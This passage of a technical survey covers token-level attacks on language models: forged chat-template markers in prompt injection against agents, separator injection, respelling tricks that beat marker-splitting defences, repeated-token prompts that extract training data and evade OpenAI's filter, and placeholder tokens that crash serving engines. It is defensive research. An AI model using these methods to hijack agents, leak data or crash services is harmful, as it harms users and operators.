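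The plugin covers five formats, including ChatML (used by the Qwen models), an older Llama format, and role names written as plain words. For any given target model, most of these are not special tokens, so the test largely measures how the model reacts to text that resembles a template. The documentation doesn't list Llama 3's headers.

A positive result can also be misleading. Users are normally allowed to ask for a fixed reply, so a model that gives one may be obeying the user. Sending the same request without markers would show whether they made a difference. A better test would use an application whose real system message forbids something, and check whether a forged system turn can get the model to do it when a plain request can't. The oracle can also report a false positive if the model quotes the code string while refusing.

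### How much forged markers help an attacker

Chang, Jun and Lee presented the most detailed comparison of forged markers with plain text at ICLR 2026. They used test cases from InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent gives the agent a single simulated tool response, and its 1,054 cases contain attacks meant to cause direct harm or steal data. AgentDojo runs complete multi-step tasks, and the researchers used 389 cases from office chat, travel booking and banking. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the injected task. The attacker could change only the tool's output and knew neither the user's request nor the system prompt.

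The researchers compared two kinds of injected text, each with and without markers. The first was a direct instruction, preceded by a line telling the model to ignore everything else. The second was an invented seven-turn conversation in which a user explains why the task is necessary and the assistant agrees to do it. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and the researchers checked them. The table gives the attack success rates in percent for the six open models, first without markers and then with each model's own markers.

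| Model | InjecAgent, instruction | InjecAgent, conversation | AgentDojo, instruction | AgentDojo, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 8.5 → 39.4 | 10.7 → 65.9 | 17.5 → 54.8 | 60.9 → 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 → 14.2 | 0.1 → 16.9 | 0.3 → 51.4 | 3.6 → 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1 → 79.4 | 16.6 → 88.3 | 1.0 → 17.2 | 1.8 → 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 → 57.3 | 0.1 → 71.5 | 0.3 → 20.3 | 17.5 → 48.1 |
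| Kimi K2 | 15.7 → 67.4 | 17.2 → 61.0 | 5.9 → 29.3 | 12.3 → 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 → 17.7 | 1.6 → 10.4 | 6.1 → 19.3 | 23.7 → 24.7 |
| Average | 15.1 → 45.9 | 7.7 → 52.3 | 5.2 → 32.1 | 20.0 → 39.0 |

Markers raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, although three of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. Two of those three are for Grok-2, whose template uses a light separator and ordinary role names.

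The most striking result was for gpt-oss. On AgentDojo, it ignored nearly every plain instruction from a tool, as OpenAI's order of priority requires, but carried out half of them when they came with forged markers. Apparently the model had learned to ignore instructions in a tool's turn but still treated forged markers as the real end of that turn.

Persuasion also accounts for part of the danger. Against Qwen3 on AgentDojo, the invented conversation without markers succeeded 60.9% of the time, more often than the direct instruction with markers. Combining the conversation with markers gave the highest average success rates, but against Kimi K2 this combination did worse than the direct instruction with markers. Adding more turns to the conversation made little difference.

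For models whose templates have markers for reasoning or tool calls, the researchers also forged a short piece of the model's reasoning or the start of a tool call. The forged tool call raised the attack's success rate against GLM-4.5 on AgentDojo from 20.3% to 36.0% but didn't help against gpt-oss.

Attacks also interfere with the user's task. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack, 50.9% with a plain injected instruction and 28.3% when the injected instruction used forged markers. A tester who counts only successful attacks would miss cases in which the agent completes neither the attacker's task nor the user's.

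### Markers from another family

An attacker often doesn't know which model an agent runs on. Chang and colleagues therefore tested each model with markers from other model families, and also tested three closed models whose templates are secret.

On InjecAgent, putting an injected instruction inside another model's markers often made the target model less likely to follow it. Llama 4 followed 50.1% of instructions without markers but only 14.0% to 40.5% of those in another model's markers, perhaps because the unfamiliar punctuation made the text look less like an instruction. But Qwen3's markers raised the rate from 9.6% to 31.7% for GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

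To explain the differences, the researchers measured how similarly models represent the templates. They joined each family's role markers into one string, ran it through smaller models from three of the families, and compared the resulting internal vectors. The attack succeeded more often when the foreign template was more similar to the target's own.

Besides similarity, a shared marker may explain some of the transfer. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 had some of the highest transfer rates, with 53.7% for Qwen's markers on Kimi and 35.8% for Kimi's markers on Qwen. The researchers' list of markers shows that both families end a turn with the same string. Each model therefore received part of its own template, which may have reached it as a real special token.

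The researchers also suggest that closed models have templates like those of their open relatives, but success rates are an unreliable way to guess a hidden template. Markers from gpt-oss did raise the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%. Against Grok-3 on InjecAgent, however, markers from Google's Gemma 3 worked best, at 50.9%, compared with 19.7% for those from Grok-2.

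An attacker can avoid guessing which family's markers to use by putting the markers of several families one after another. On the three models tested, this worked better than plain text, and the results varied less than with one family chosen at random. A tester can use the same method for a quick first check, but then has to remove one family at a time to find out which markers worked.

### What one extra user marker does

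In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that studied glitch tokens, tested smaller changes to the template. They used seven- or eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.

The first experiment swapped the user and assistant markers around ordinary test questions. Accuracy was highest with the normal template. For Llama 3, the best and worst arrangements differed by 24.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. The marker after the question mattered more than the one before it, which makes sense because it marks whose words come next.

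They then put two questions into one user turn, separated either by a line break or by an extra user marker. To measure which question the model preferred, they asked each pair in both orders. Let F be the share of prompts in which the model follows the instruction placed first, and L the share in which it follows the one placed last. The positional bias index is

B = ½ [(F₁ − L₁) + (F₂ − L₂)]

where the subscripts stand for the two orders. An index of 1 means that the model follows only the first instruction, and −1 means that it follows only the last. (The paper's printed definition tracks each instruction instead of its position, which would measure a preference for one task, but the reported values fit the version given here.)

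With a line break, the average index was 0.252, a mild preference for the first question. With the extra marker, it was −0.909, meaning the models answered almost only the last question. When the pair was a multiple-choice question and a classification task, Llama 3's index fell from 0.929 with the line break to −0.999 with the marker.

The researchers call this a bias, but it is also what a model should do if it treats the marker as real, because in a normal conversation it is supposed to answer the latest user turn. They attribute the behavior to training that rewards only a single response per turn, although they didn't train a model differently to check.

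Their attention analysis agrees with the index. They scored each word by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output. For Llama 3, adding the marker lowered the average score of a word in the first question from 0.099 to 0.044 and raised it in the second from 0.068 to 0.125. Chang and colleagues found a similar shift in agents, where forged markers raised the attacker's share of attention from 49% to 68% in gpt-oss and from 47% to 54% in Qwen3. These figures don't explain why the marker changes which question the model answers, because a model that answers only the second question will depend mostly on the words of that question, whatever the cause.

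An attacker can exploit the effect by placing a user marker, sometimes with a made-up assistant reply, between the genuine request and an injected one. When Li and colleagues added such markers to three handwritten injection methods, the average success rate rose by 18.2 percentage points. The markers also helped two programs that search for injections automatically. One program's success rate rose from 23.3% to 97.7%, and the other needed 8.8 queries per case instead of 28, though the researchers ran these programs on only a small sample.

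### Real token IDs or familiar text?

Two explanations fit most of these results. The model may respond to the token ID of a real role marker, or it may treat text formatted like a chat transcript as a change of speaker. Splitting typed markers into ordinary tokens would prevent only the first effect.

Chang and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because they reached the models through an online service and couldn't see which IDs the models received. Two of their tests also seem to conflict. When they changed a tenth of the template's characters at random, the attack still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models tested. This suggests that the exact ID isn't necessary, although some real markers probably survived, since a 12-character marker has about a 28% chance of staying intact. When they instead replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, the success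 rate against gpt-oss on AgentDojo fell from 51.4% to 0.3%, the same as plain text. That test changed both the IDs and the characters, so it doesn't show which mattered.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, provide the best evidence that the text of a message influences which role a model treats it as having. They wrapped passages from web pages in the markers of five roles in turn, and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal values which role it was processing. Since the words were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to real user messages placed inside tool markers. In four models, the classifier still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role never more than 20%.

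They also wrote 212 ways of introducing the same malicious command to an agent. Some stated that the text came from the user, and others imitated the chat headers of other models. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier gave the command the lowest user scores and 70% of the time when it gave the highest. Plain words can therefore change which role a model assigns to text, even with the real tool markers still in place. These results don't show what happens when an attacker gets a real role marker into the data.

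In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of tokenization by keeping the text of each InjecAgent case the same and changing only its token IDs. The forged markers had their real IDs in one version and were split into ordinary tokens in the other. The first version is realistic because in version 0.11.0 of the serving engine vLLM, a marker typed into a user's message or a tool result reaches the model as a real special token.

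Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, which might affect the model by itself. The researchers therefore made a third version, which keeps the real markers and splits ordinary words elsewhere until the number of tokens is the same. They call the difference in success between this version and the one with split markers the identity gap:

Δ = ASR(real IDs, ordinary words split) − ASR(markers split)

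The next table gives the results, in percent, for the cases that aim at direct harm. The last column shows the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Real IDs, ordinary words split | Markers split | Role names in plain words | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 59 |

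For three of the four models, most of the attack's success comes from the real special-token IDs. On Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, markers split into ordinary tokens succeeded even less often than role names written in plain words. The extra tokens from splitting had little effect, since splitting ordinary words changed the success rate by less than two points.

Qwen3-8B responds mainly to the markers' text. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the attack's success rate by another 39 points on this model and by no more than 10 on any other, so Qwen3 evidently recognises the exact spelling of its markers. It also seems to need reasoning to interpret that spelling. With reasoning switched off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while real markers worked slightly better, and the gap between the two widened to 50 points.

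An earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues found no effect from splitting the markers on the same model. According to Zhan and colleagues, Deng's team measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which was already so close to 100% that it barely changed. When Zhan's team split the markers in the same way and counted completed attacks, the success rate fell by 54 points.

The researchers next replaced only the embedding at each marker's position. On Llama 3.1, the average embedding of the marker's fragments gave 58.4% success. The embedding of the nearest ordinary token gave 98.4%, the same as the real marker, and that of an unrelated special token gave 96.1%. So Llama responds to a region of the embedding space, and the particular ID isn't essential. On Qwen3-8B, the nearest ordinary token did no better than splitting the marker into fragments.

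These findings are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, because a model can infer roles from style and still treat a real marker as stronger evidence. The two teams also mostly tested different models. Models can learn to rely on markers even when the markers have no special ID. Vicuna's role markers are ordinary words, but adding an extra one still moved its positional index from 0.301 to −0.995 on pairs of classification tasks.

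The gap is smaller in longer tasks. On AgentDojo, Zhan and colleagues measured a gap of 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. On a second set of AgentDojo tasks, with Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS added, the gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task area.

### Removing or splitting forged markers

A filter that deletes known markers reduces a forged turn to plain text. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade it by inserting a character into each marker. Against Llama 3, injections that asked for a dangerous output succeeded 58% of the time with intact markers, 19% after filtering, and 38% to 44% with altered markers that the filter missed. Deleting a string can also join the text on either side into a new marker, so a filter should repeat its search until it finds nothing. Filtering also damages legitimate documents about chat templates.

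Splitting markers into ordinary tokens preserves the document, and Zhan and colleagues' table shows how much it can help. But Hugging Face's splitting option covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many developers declare tool markers as ordinary added tokens, which the option leaves whole. The researchers examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found this problem in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the models. When they forged turns from these tool markers alone, using real IDs gave the attacker another 9.4 to 19.9 points.

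Their own encoder tokenizes trusted and untrusted text separately, and for the untrusted text it uses a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't match special tokens. The copy has to keep the ordinary splitting and merging steps, because calling the merging code directly skips the earlier steps, drops leading spaces and returns nothing for an emoji. A test with plain English markers would miss this bug, so a fuzzer should include accents, emoji and leading spaces and check that decoding the tokens returns the original text.

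Kimi K2 needs another method because five of its tool markers are in the base vocabulary, where ordinary merging can produce them. For this model, the encoder divides the text into the fewest tokens possible without using a forbidden ID. Such a division always exists because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

Even perfect splitting doesn't stop an attacker who adapts. Zhan and colleagues tried six fixed ways of respelling the markers, then searched more than a hundred candidates for each model. The table gives the best success rates, in percent, for direct harm.

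| Model | No defence | Markers split, best of six respellings | Markers split, best found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

The search nearly cancelled the benefit of splitting, which had appeared to remove about half of the danger for Llama and more for GLM in tests with only the six respellings. For every model except Qwen3-8B, the best candidate replaced each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar embedding. Splitting is still worthwhile because it defeats the simple attack with almost no downside, but testing with a fixed list of strings will overstate how well it works.

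### Warnings, detectors and training

Some defences leave the markers in place and try to make the model or a second program more likely to reject an attack. Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on Qwen3 and Grok-3: a warning not to obey tool output, delimiters around that output, and a repetition of the user's request. With each prompt, attacks using forged markers still succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence. The prompts are therefore insufficient, but this comparison doesn't measure how much they help. In Li and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, repeating the instructions raised the share of attacks that revealed the system prompt from 12.4% to 25.3%.

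Chang and colleagues also tried two programs that scan tool output for injections. Both reduced successful attacks, but they discard the whole output when they find something suspicious, so the agent often couldn't finish the user's task. Forged markers make an attack more persuasive to the model but also easier for a scanner to spot, and the invented conversation got past both programs more easily without markers.

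Training can teach a model to ignore instructions in data. StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, trains a model on examples that contain instructions in both the prompt and the data, and rewards it for following only those in the prompt. It was the most effective defence overall in Li and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, but it also changed how the model responded to an extra user marker. With the marker, the model's positional index went from −0.942 before the training to 0.948 afterwards, which means it switched from answering only the last question to answering only the first. It would therefore also ignore a second question that the user really asked.

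It isn't clear whether such training weakens a model's response to real markers or only makes it give less weight to familiar wording. Ordinary instruction tuning strengthens the response to real markers. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions, and the tuned version gave real markers more weight in every pair. They suggest repeating their comparison of identical texts with real and split markers on models trained with StruQ and similar methods. If the gap between real and split markers stayed as wide, the training would not have removed the real markers' influence.

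## Control characters and repeated tokens sent to deployed chat models

Ordinary text can disrupt a chat model even if the service splits every forged marker into ordinary tokens. In 2023, researchers found that long runs of one character or word made ChatGPT ignore its instructions or recite text from its training data. They sent only text to OpenAI's models and couldn't see inside them. Later work on open models suggests that such runs can imitate the effect of a start-of-text token.

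### Control characters are ordinary text

Control characters date from teleprinters and early terminals. A backspace moves the cursor back one position, and a carriage return moves it to the start of the line. Terminal escape codes are sequences that begin with the escape character and can change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen. Unicode also contains invisible characters.

A tokenizer normally treats control characters and repeated tokens as text, not as special tokens, and their IDs have no function in the chat template. The model may still react oddly to them. Also, if a program prints the model's answer in a terminal without cleaning it, the terminal will execute any escape codes in the answer. So a tester needs one oracle to check the answer's meaning and another to check its raw characters.

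### Dropbox's backspaces

In April 2023, security engineers at Dropbox, a file-storage company, were reviewing products built on OpenAI's models when they found that control characters could make a model ignore part of a prompt. In *Don't you (forget NLP)*, Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023) describe sending GPT-3.5 two unrelated questions in one message, with control characters between them. The model answered both questions when they were separated by one carriage return, but only the second when there were 350 or more. This failure is easy to detect because the tester only has to check whether the first answer is there.

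A carriage return lets a terminal overwrite a line, so the engineers wondered whether the model was behaving like a terminal. If it was, backspaces should also have erased the first question. But 4,000 real backspace characters, nearly enough to fill the model's 4,096-token limit, had no effect, while 450 copies of `\b`, the two-character string programmers write for a backspace, did work. That string doesn't move a cursor, so the model was evidently not behaving like a terminal.

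A real backspace is easy to confuse with the two-character string of a backslash and a "b", because JSON, the format in which programs send requests to the model, writes a backspace as those same two characters. To send the string itself, a program has to add a second backslash. The engineers therefore show readers how to inspect the bytes that reach OpenAI's server.

The engineers next tried a realistic template for answering questions about a document. It instructed the model to answer only from the supplied text, to give a fixed refusal if the answer wasn't there, and to follow no further instructions. They put between 331 and 3,831 typed backspaces before each of six questions, four of which are shown in the table.

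| Question | Expected answer | What happened as the number of backspaces rose |
|---|---|---|
| What the text is | A test | At 1,355, ignored the instructions and the text; at 3,831, discussed a cubic polynomial |
| A film trivia question | The fixed refusal | At 587, named the film |
| The meaning of life | The fixed refusal | At 1,355, reworded the refusal; at 2,379, answered |
| The first 100 words of the prompt | Unspecified, as a test for leaks | At 587, gave the supplied text; at 3,831, listed digits of π |

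The exact counts mean little because the engineers roughly doubled the number of extra backspaces at most steps, and their published script sends only one request per step. The version of GPT-4 with a limit of about 8,000 tokens resisted the method, but the 32,000-token version showed similar effects with more than 10,000 backspaces.

Dropbox then used a set of test scripts, *llm-security* (2023), to compare many repeated sequences, including combinations of a space and another character. By October 2023, its engineers had concluded that control characters weren't essential. Breitenbach and Wood report in *Bye Bye Bye* (2024) that repeating an ordinary English word 16,000 times between the same two questions also made GPT-3.5 skip the first one. The model then repeated one sentence until it reached its token limit. Repeated tokens seemed to be the cause, but the real backspaces had failed,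 which suggests that not every token works.

A fuzzer for this kind of bug should count tokens as well as characters. One word Breitenbach and Wood used is a single token with a leading space and three without, so omitting the space changes the test. With a vocabulary like Gemma's, which has single tokens for runs of spaces, a thousand typed spaces may produce far fewer tokens.

### Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever

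Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a more serious effect in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When they asked gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to repeat a word forever, it typically did so several hundred times and then diverged, meaning that it began writing something else. Much of the new text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the training data.

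OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers combined public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched text in this dataset. When they gave the model random snippets from Wikipedia, only 0.02% of its output met this test. The repetition request raised the rate about 150-fold, to roughly 3%.

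For $200, the team extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), gives a count of 27,171. In the 2023 paper, 16.9% of the outputs the team checked for personal information contained memorized details such as phone numbers or email addresses.

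These figures are probably too low. The researchers searched the web by hand for text from 494 outputs and found matches for 150, while their dataset contained matches for only 70.

The most productive word in their comparison yielded 164 times as much training data as the least productive. Only single-token words worked at all. On a related model that reports token probabilities, the researchers found that the probability of another repeat fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats of a one-token word. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

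### A filter for one token, then for several

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and published their paper in November. By then, OpenAI had begun to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood got around this filter by repeating strings of two tokens. One string, repeated 2,048 times, made GPT-3.5 produce text from a programming tool's manual. Another, repeated 12,000 times, made GPT-4 produce a passage from the Book of Genesis.

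Nasr's team relied mainly on the model to write the repeats, while Dropbox filled the prompt with them. That difference may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that only single tokens work. When Dropbox asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, the model did so for more than 10,700 tokens, until the connection timed out after ten minutes. This agrees with what Nasr's team saw.

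The two-token strings clearly disrupted the models, but Dropbox's evidence of memorization is weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues. The matches with the manual were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, so none would have passed the 50-token test. The repeated string also contained the tool's name, which might have prompted the model to quote the manual. The Bible passage is widely available, the match wasn't exact, and GPT-4 didn't produce it every time.

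OpenAI nevertheless confirmed both cases as vulnerabilities that exposed training data. Dropbox reported them on 24 January 2024, and five days later it found that the service rejected prompts that repeated strings of several tokens. OpenAI had also added a time limit for long requests, though it didn't confirm the slow responses as a bug.

### Why repetition can resemble the start of a text

Nasr and colleagues suspected that repetition had the same effect as an end-of-document marker, which users couldn't insert through OpenAI's service. They found that in an early Llama model, the internal vectors of repeated tokens became increasingly similar to the start-of-text token's vector.

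Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this similarity to a particular circuit. Many models give the first token a very large share of their attention, whatever it is. This "attention sink" absorbs attention that the model doesn't need elsewhere, and earlier research had found that it helps the model write fluently. In Llama 2, it forms in three steps:

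1. In the first attention layer, each token attends mainly to tokens that differ from it. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive internal vector.
2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this vector and make it much larger.
3. Later layers give the enlarged vector a great deal of attention.

A long run of identical tokens interferes with the first step. Suppose that k other tokens come before n copies of the same token. At the last copy, the share of attention left for the other tokens is at most

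k / (k + n e^(−c))

where c is the largest difference between any two attention scores. With ten other tokens and c = 3, this share is at most 17% after 1,000 copies and 2% after 10,000. The copies all contribute the same content, so the result approaches what the layer would produce for a single token on its own. The neurons then respond to the copies as they do to the first token, and the copies attract the attention that normally goes to the start of a text.

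To test this explanation, the researchers measured the length of the internal vectors. For several repeated words, the vectors grew towards the length of the start-of-text token's vector as the number of repeats increased. When the researchers set the output of the suspected neurons to zero, the vectors for both the start token and the repeated words shrank. This is good evidence that the same neurons enlarge both.

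Producing the effect took 450 repeats in a Llama 1 model, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would have missed it in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.

The proposed fix takes the responsible neuron's value at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and uses it for every later token. In the published examples, a patched Llama model kept repeating a word correctly, but Yona and colleagues don't give a success rate. They tested for side effects on five general benchmarks and call the effects negligible. For Llama 2, no score fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. These drops are small but consistent enough to deserve another check.

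A filter for exact repetition is easier to install but doesn't change the circuit. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2's first layer processes the tokens within certain groups in the same way, and that two different tokens from one group can also create attention sinks. This might explain why Dropbox's two-token strings worked, but the researchers didn't test those strings or measure how often their own method causes divergence.

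The circuit also doesn't explain why a model that loses track of its position in the text would reproduce training data. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and their main example of leaked text only paraphrases a web page. Some tokens in Llama 2 create no sink when repeated, which fits the large differences between words in ChatGPT.

How a model represents position also matters. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-2 XL, which adds a separate learned vector at each position, still gives the first token much of its attention when all the tokens are the same. OpenAI hasn't published the design of GPT-3.5, so outsiders can't check whether this circuit caused the failures in ChatGPT.

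### Later tests

Divergence is common in other models, but they seldom reproduce training data. All 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested diverged. The two Pythia models they highlight reproduced training data in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens in those answers were memorized.

Google has since run a similar test on newer models. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives divergence rates of about 69% for two Gemini 2.0 models and 59% for the Gemini 2.5 family. Google classified about 0.2% of the resulting text as memorized.

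The amount of memorized text a model outputs is a better measure of harm than its divergence rate, which alone indicates little about danger. Nasr and colleagues define a model as diverging if it first repeats the word and then writes something else. Taken literally, this would include a model that stops after a while and sensibly explains that it won't continue forever.

Some researchers have looked for signs that a model is about to recite training data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) links such recitation to successive spikes in the entropy of the model's predictions, and tries to cause these spikes. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) studies a different failure, in which a model can't stop repeating itself. One of its tests puts repeated tokens at the start of the model's answer, so an outside tester could run it only on a service that lets users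 write the beginning of the reply.

Automated scanners could make such tests routine. In *dropbox repeated token attack*, dchiitmalla proposed adding a generator and an oracle for Dropbox's attack to garak, an open-source program that checks language models for weaknesses. The proposal was still awaiting a decision in August 2025.

### What a text-only test can't show

OpenAI's filters returned an error, so Dropbox could tell that something had blocked its prompts. A provider could instead silently shorten a long run of repeated tokens before the prompt reaches the model. The tester would get a normal answer and might wrongly conclude that the model handles repetition well. Even when a filter returns an error, the tester can't tell whether the model behind it has changed.

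Outside testing can also badly underestimate what a model has memorized. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from gpt-3.5-turbo and gave the same model the beginning of each. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly only 3.5% of the time, while a related model without the chat training did so 75% of the time. The chat model had already produced all of these passages, so it had memorized even the ones it failed to complete.

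As with forged markers, the cause of a forgotten question may lie outside the model. For example, the server might cut off the beginning of a long message. This is unlikely in Dropbox's first experiment, where 350 carriage returns took up less than a tenth of the token limit. It is more plausible with thousands of repeats, so the tester should then check the number of input tokens that the provider reports.

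Providers can also replace a model without changing its name, so a failed replication may only mean that the tester reached a newer version. Even the same weights can behave differently when run in a less precise number format. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, gave open models each token twice and recorded the most probable next token. Switching to a less precise format changed that prediction for 2% of the tokens in one model and 80% in another. His inputs were only two tokens long, so the result doesn't directly apply to long runs, but a provider could make the same switch to save memory without telling its users.

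## Crashes in the software that serves models

A strange token that makes a model respond badly usually affects one answer. If the same token crashes the serving engine, many users can lose their answers at once, because engines process requests from different users together to make fuller use of the graphics processor.

*Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference in December 2025, showed that a chat message with no attachment can cause such a failure. Pengyu Ding of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Ziteng Xu of Ant Group and their colleagues sent messages containing placeholder tokens, which normally stand in for an image or video. They sent nearly the same message to several engines, which failed in different ways.

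### Placeholders without a picture

vLLM's documentation describes code that replaces each placeholder with tokens for the attached data, so that the tokens and the data stay consistent. For Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that reads images and video, the engine also keeps a table with one row per attachment. Each row gives the attachment's size in time, height and width, which the engine needs to give every part of the picture a position.

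Ding and colleagues typed the markers for a video but attached nothing. In vLLM, this led to the following steps:

1. The tokenizer converted the typed markers into real special-token IDs.
2. The engine counted the placeholder IDs and arrived at one video.
3. It looked up the size of that video in the table.
4. The table was empty, so the lookup failed.

The engine took the number of videos from the text, which the user controls, and their sizes from the attachments. It never checked that the text and the attachments agreed.

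The failed lookup raised a Python error that the engine did not handle. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an advisory that credits Ding and Xu, reports that the vLLM 0.10.0 server returned an internal error. In some deployments the worker process also exited, which reduced capacity until somebody restarted it. The slides call the same failure an immediate engine crash. The damage from one message therefore seems to depend on how the operator has set up the server.

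TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine, has the same unchecked lookup. The first request only leaves the engine in a wrong internal state, and the second crashes the process that runs the graphics processor. The slides show two later errors. One is a failed internal check that a request is still in the prompt-reading phase. The other occurs on the graphics processor during a matrix multiplication. Its message includes a warning that such errors may appear at a later call than the one that caused them, so the reported line may not be the source of the error.

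Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, crashed after a single request to Google's Gemma 3. It tried to access memory outside its permitted range, and the operating system stopped it. This is potentially worse than vLLM's failure. Python raises an error for any index beyond the end of a list, but lower-level languages such as C often don't check, and the program uses whatever is at that address. If the address is valid, the program may continue with the wrong data. Ding and colleagues say further exploitation may be possible, but they demonstrate only crashes.

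A fuzzer could easily miss these bugs. The TensorRT-LLM code first searches for the marker that opens an image or video, and it probably counts a placeholder only if it comes directly after that marker. If so, trying special tokens one at a time would never trigger the lookup, but trying every ordered pair would. The fuzzer also has to keep the server running between tests, because if it restarts TensorRT-LLM each time, it never sends a second request to the damaged engine. Shrinking the failing input to the request that crashed may also remove the earlier request that caused the damage.

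### How vendors responded

Ding and colleagues also list failures on hosted services, including Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Azure, NVIDIA NIM, Meta AI, OpenRouter and SiliconFlow. They call token injection "universal", but they distinguish engines that crashed entirely from cases where only the sender's request failed. The table shows how vendors had responded by the time of the talk.

| Vendor or project | Date of report | Response |
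|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | Fixed |
| Microsoft, NVIDIA, vLLM | August 2025 | Fixed |
| Meta | August 2025 | "Self-DoS" |
| MLX (Apple's machine-learning library) | August 2025 | Not a vulnerability |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama, Hugging Face's TGI | August 2025 | No response |

NVIDIA appears twice because the researchers separately reported problems in its services and in its open-source engine, TensorRT-LLM. NVIDIA fixed the problem in its services, but the TensorRT-LLM developers hadn't answered.

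A denial of service (DoS) attack makes a service unavailable. Meta's answer means that senders can only disrupt their own session. That is a fair reason to give a bug low priority if the service isolates each request. MLX usually runs on its user's own computer, so its developers may have reasoned similarly.

The argument fails when the text comes from somebody else, as in indirect prompt injection. If a user asks a local model to summarise a web page that contains placeholder markers, a stranger's text causes the crash even though the user sent the request. The attack works against a single-user program as well as a shared server.

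### Two disagreements about the vLLM bug

The vLLM bug is CVE-2026-44222 in the public catalogue of security flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) lists 46 affected releases, from version 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0. The bug scores 6.5 out of 10 for severity under CVSS, a standard formula for rating flaws.

The description calls the attack "unauthenticated", meaning that the attacker needs no account or key, but GitHub's score of 6.5 is based on "low privileges", meaning a basic account. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a copy of the record in the US National Vulnerability Database, shows both GitHub's score and the database's own, which is 7.5 because its analysts assumed that the attacker needs no privileges. Both scores have the same impact value, 3.6, so the difference comes entirely from this assumption.

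The 7.5 score better fits a server started with the command in the advisory, because that command sets no access key and anyone who can reach the server can crash it. The 6.5 score is more accurate if an operator gives keys only to known customers. In both scores, the effect on confidentiality and integrity is zero.

It is also unclear when the developers fixed the bug. The slides from December 2025 list it as fixed, but the advisory lists every release up to 0.19.1 as vulnerable. GCVE's *GHSA-HPV8-X276-M59F* (2026) dates the advisory to 5 May 2026, nine months after the researchers reported the bug. The developers may have fixed only part of the problem at first. The slides' request uses a video placeholder and the advisory's uses an image placeholder, so one of them may have stopped working earlier. The advisory's range may also be too wide. Running both requests against each release would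 show when each stopped working. Until somebody does this, operators should follow the advisory, because if it is wrong they will only have upgraded unnecessarily.

In CIRCL's copy of the record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none", but it made that assessment the day after the record appeared. Red Hat, which sells software containing vLLM, rated the flaw high in its tracking entry, *CVE-2026-44222 vllm* (2026). The entry's status was still "new" in July 2026.

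### The protection that hardly anyone enables

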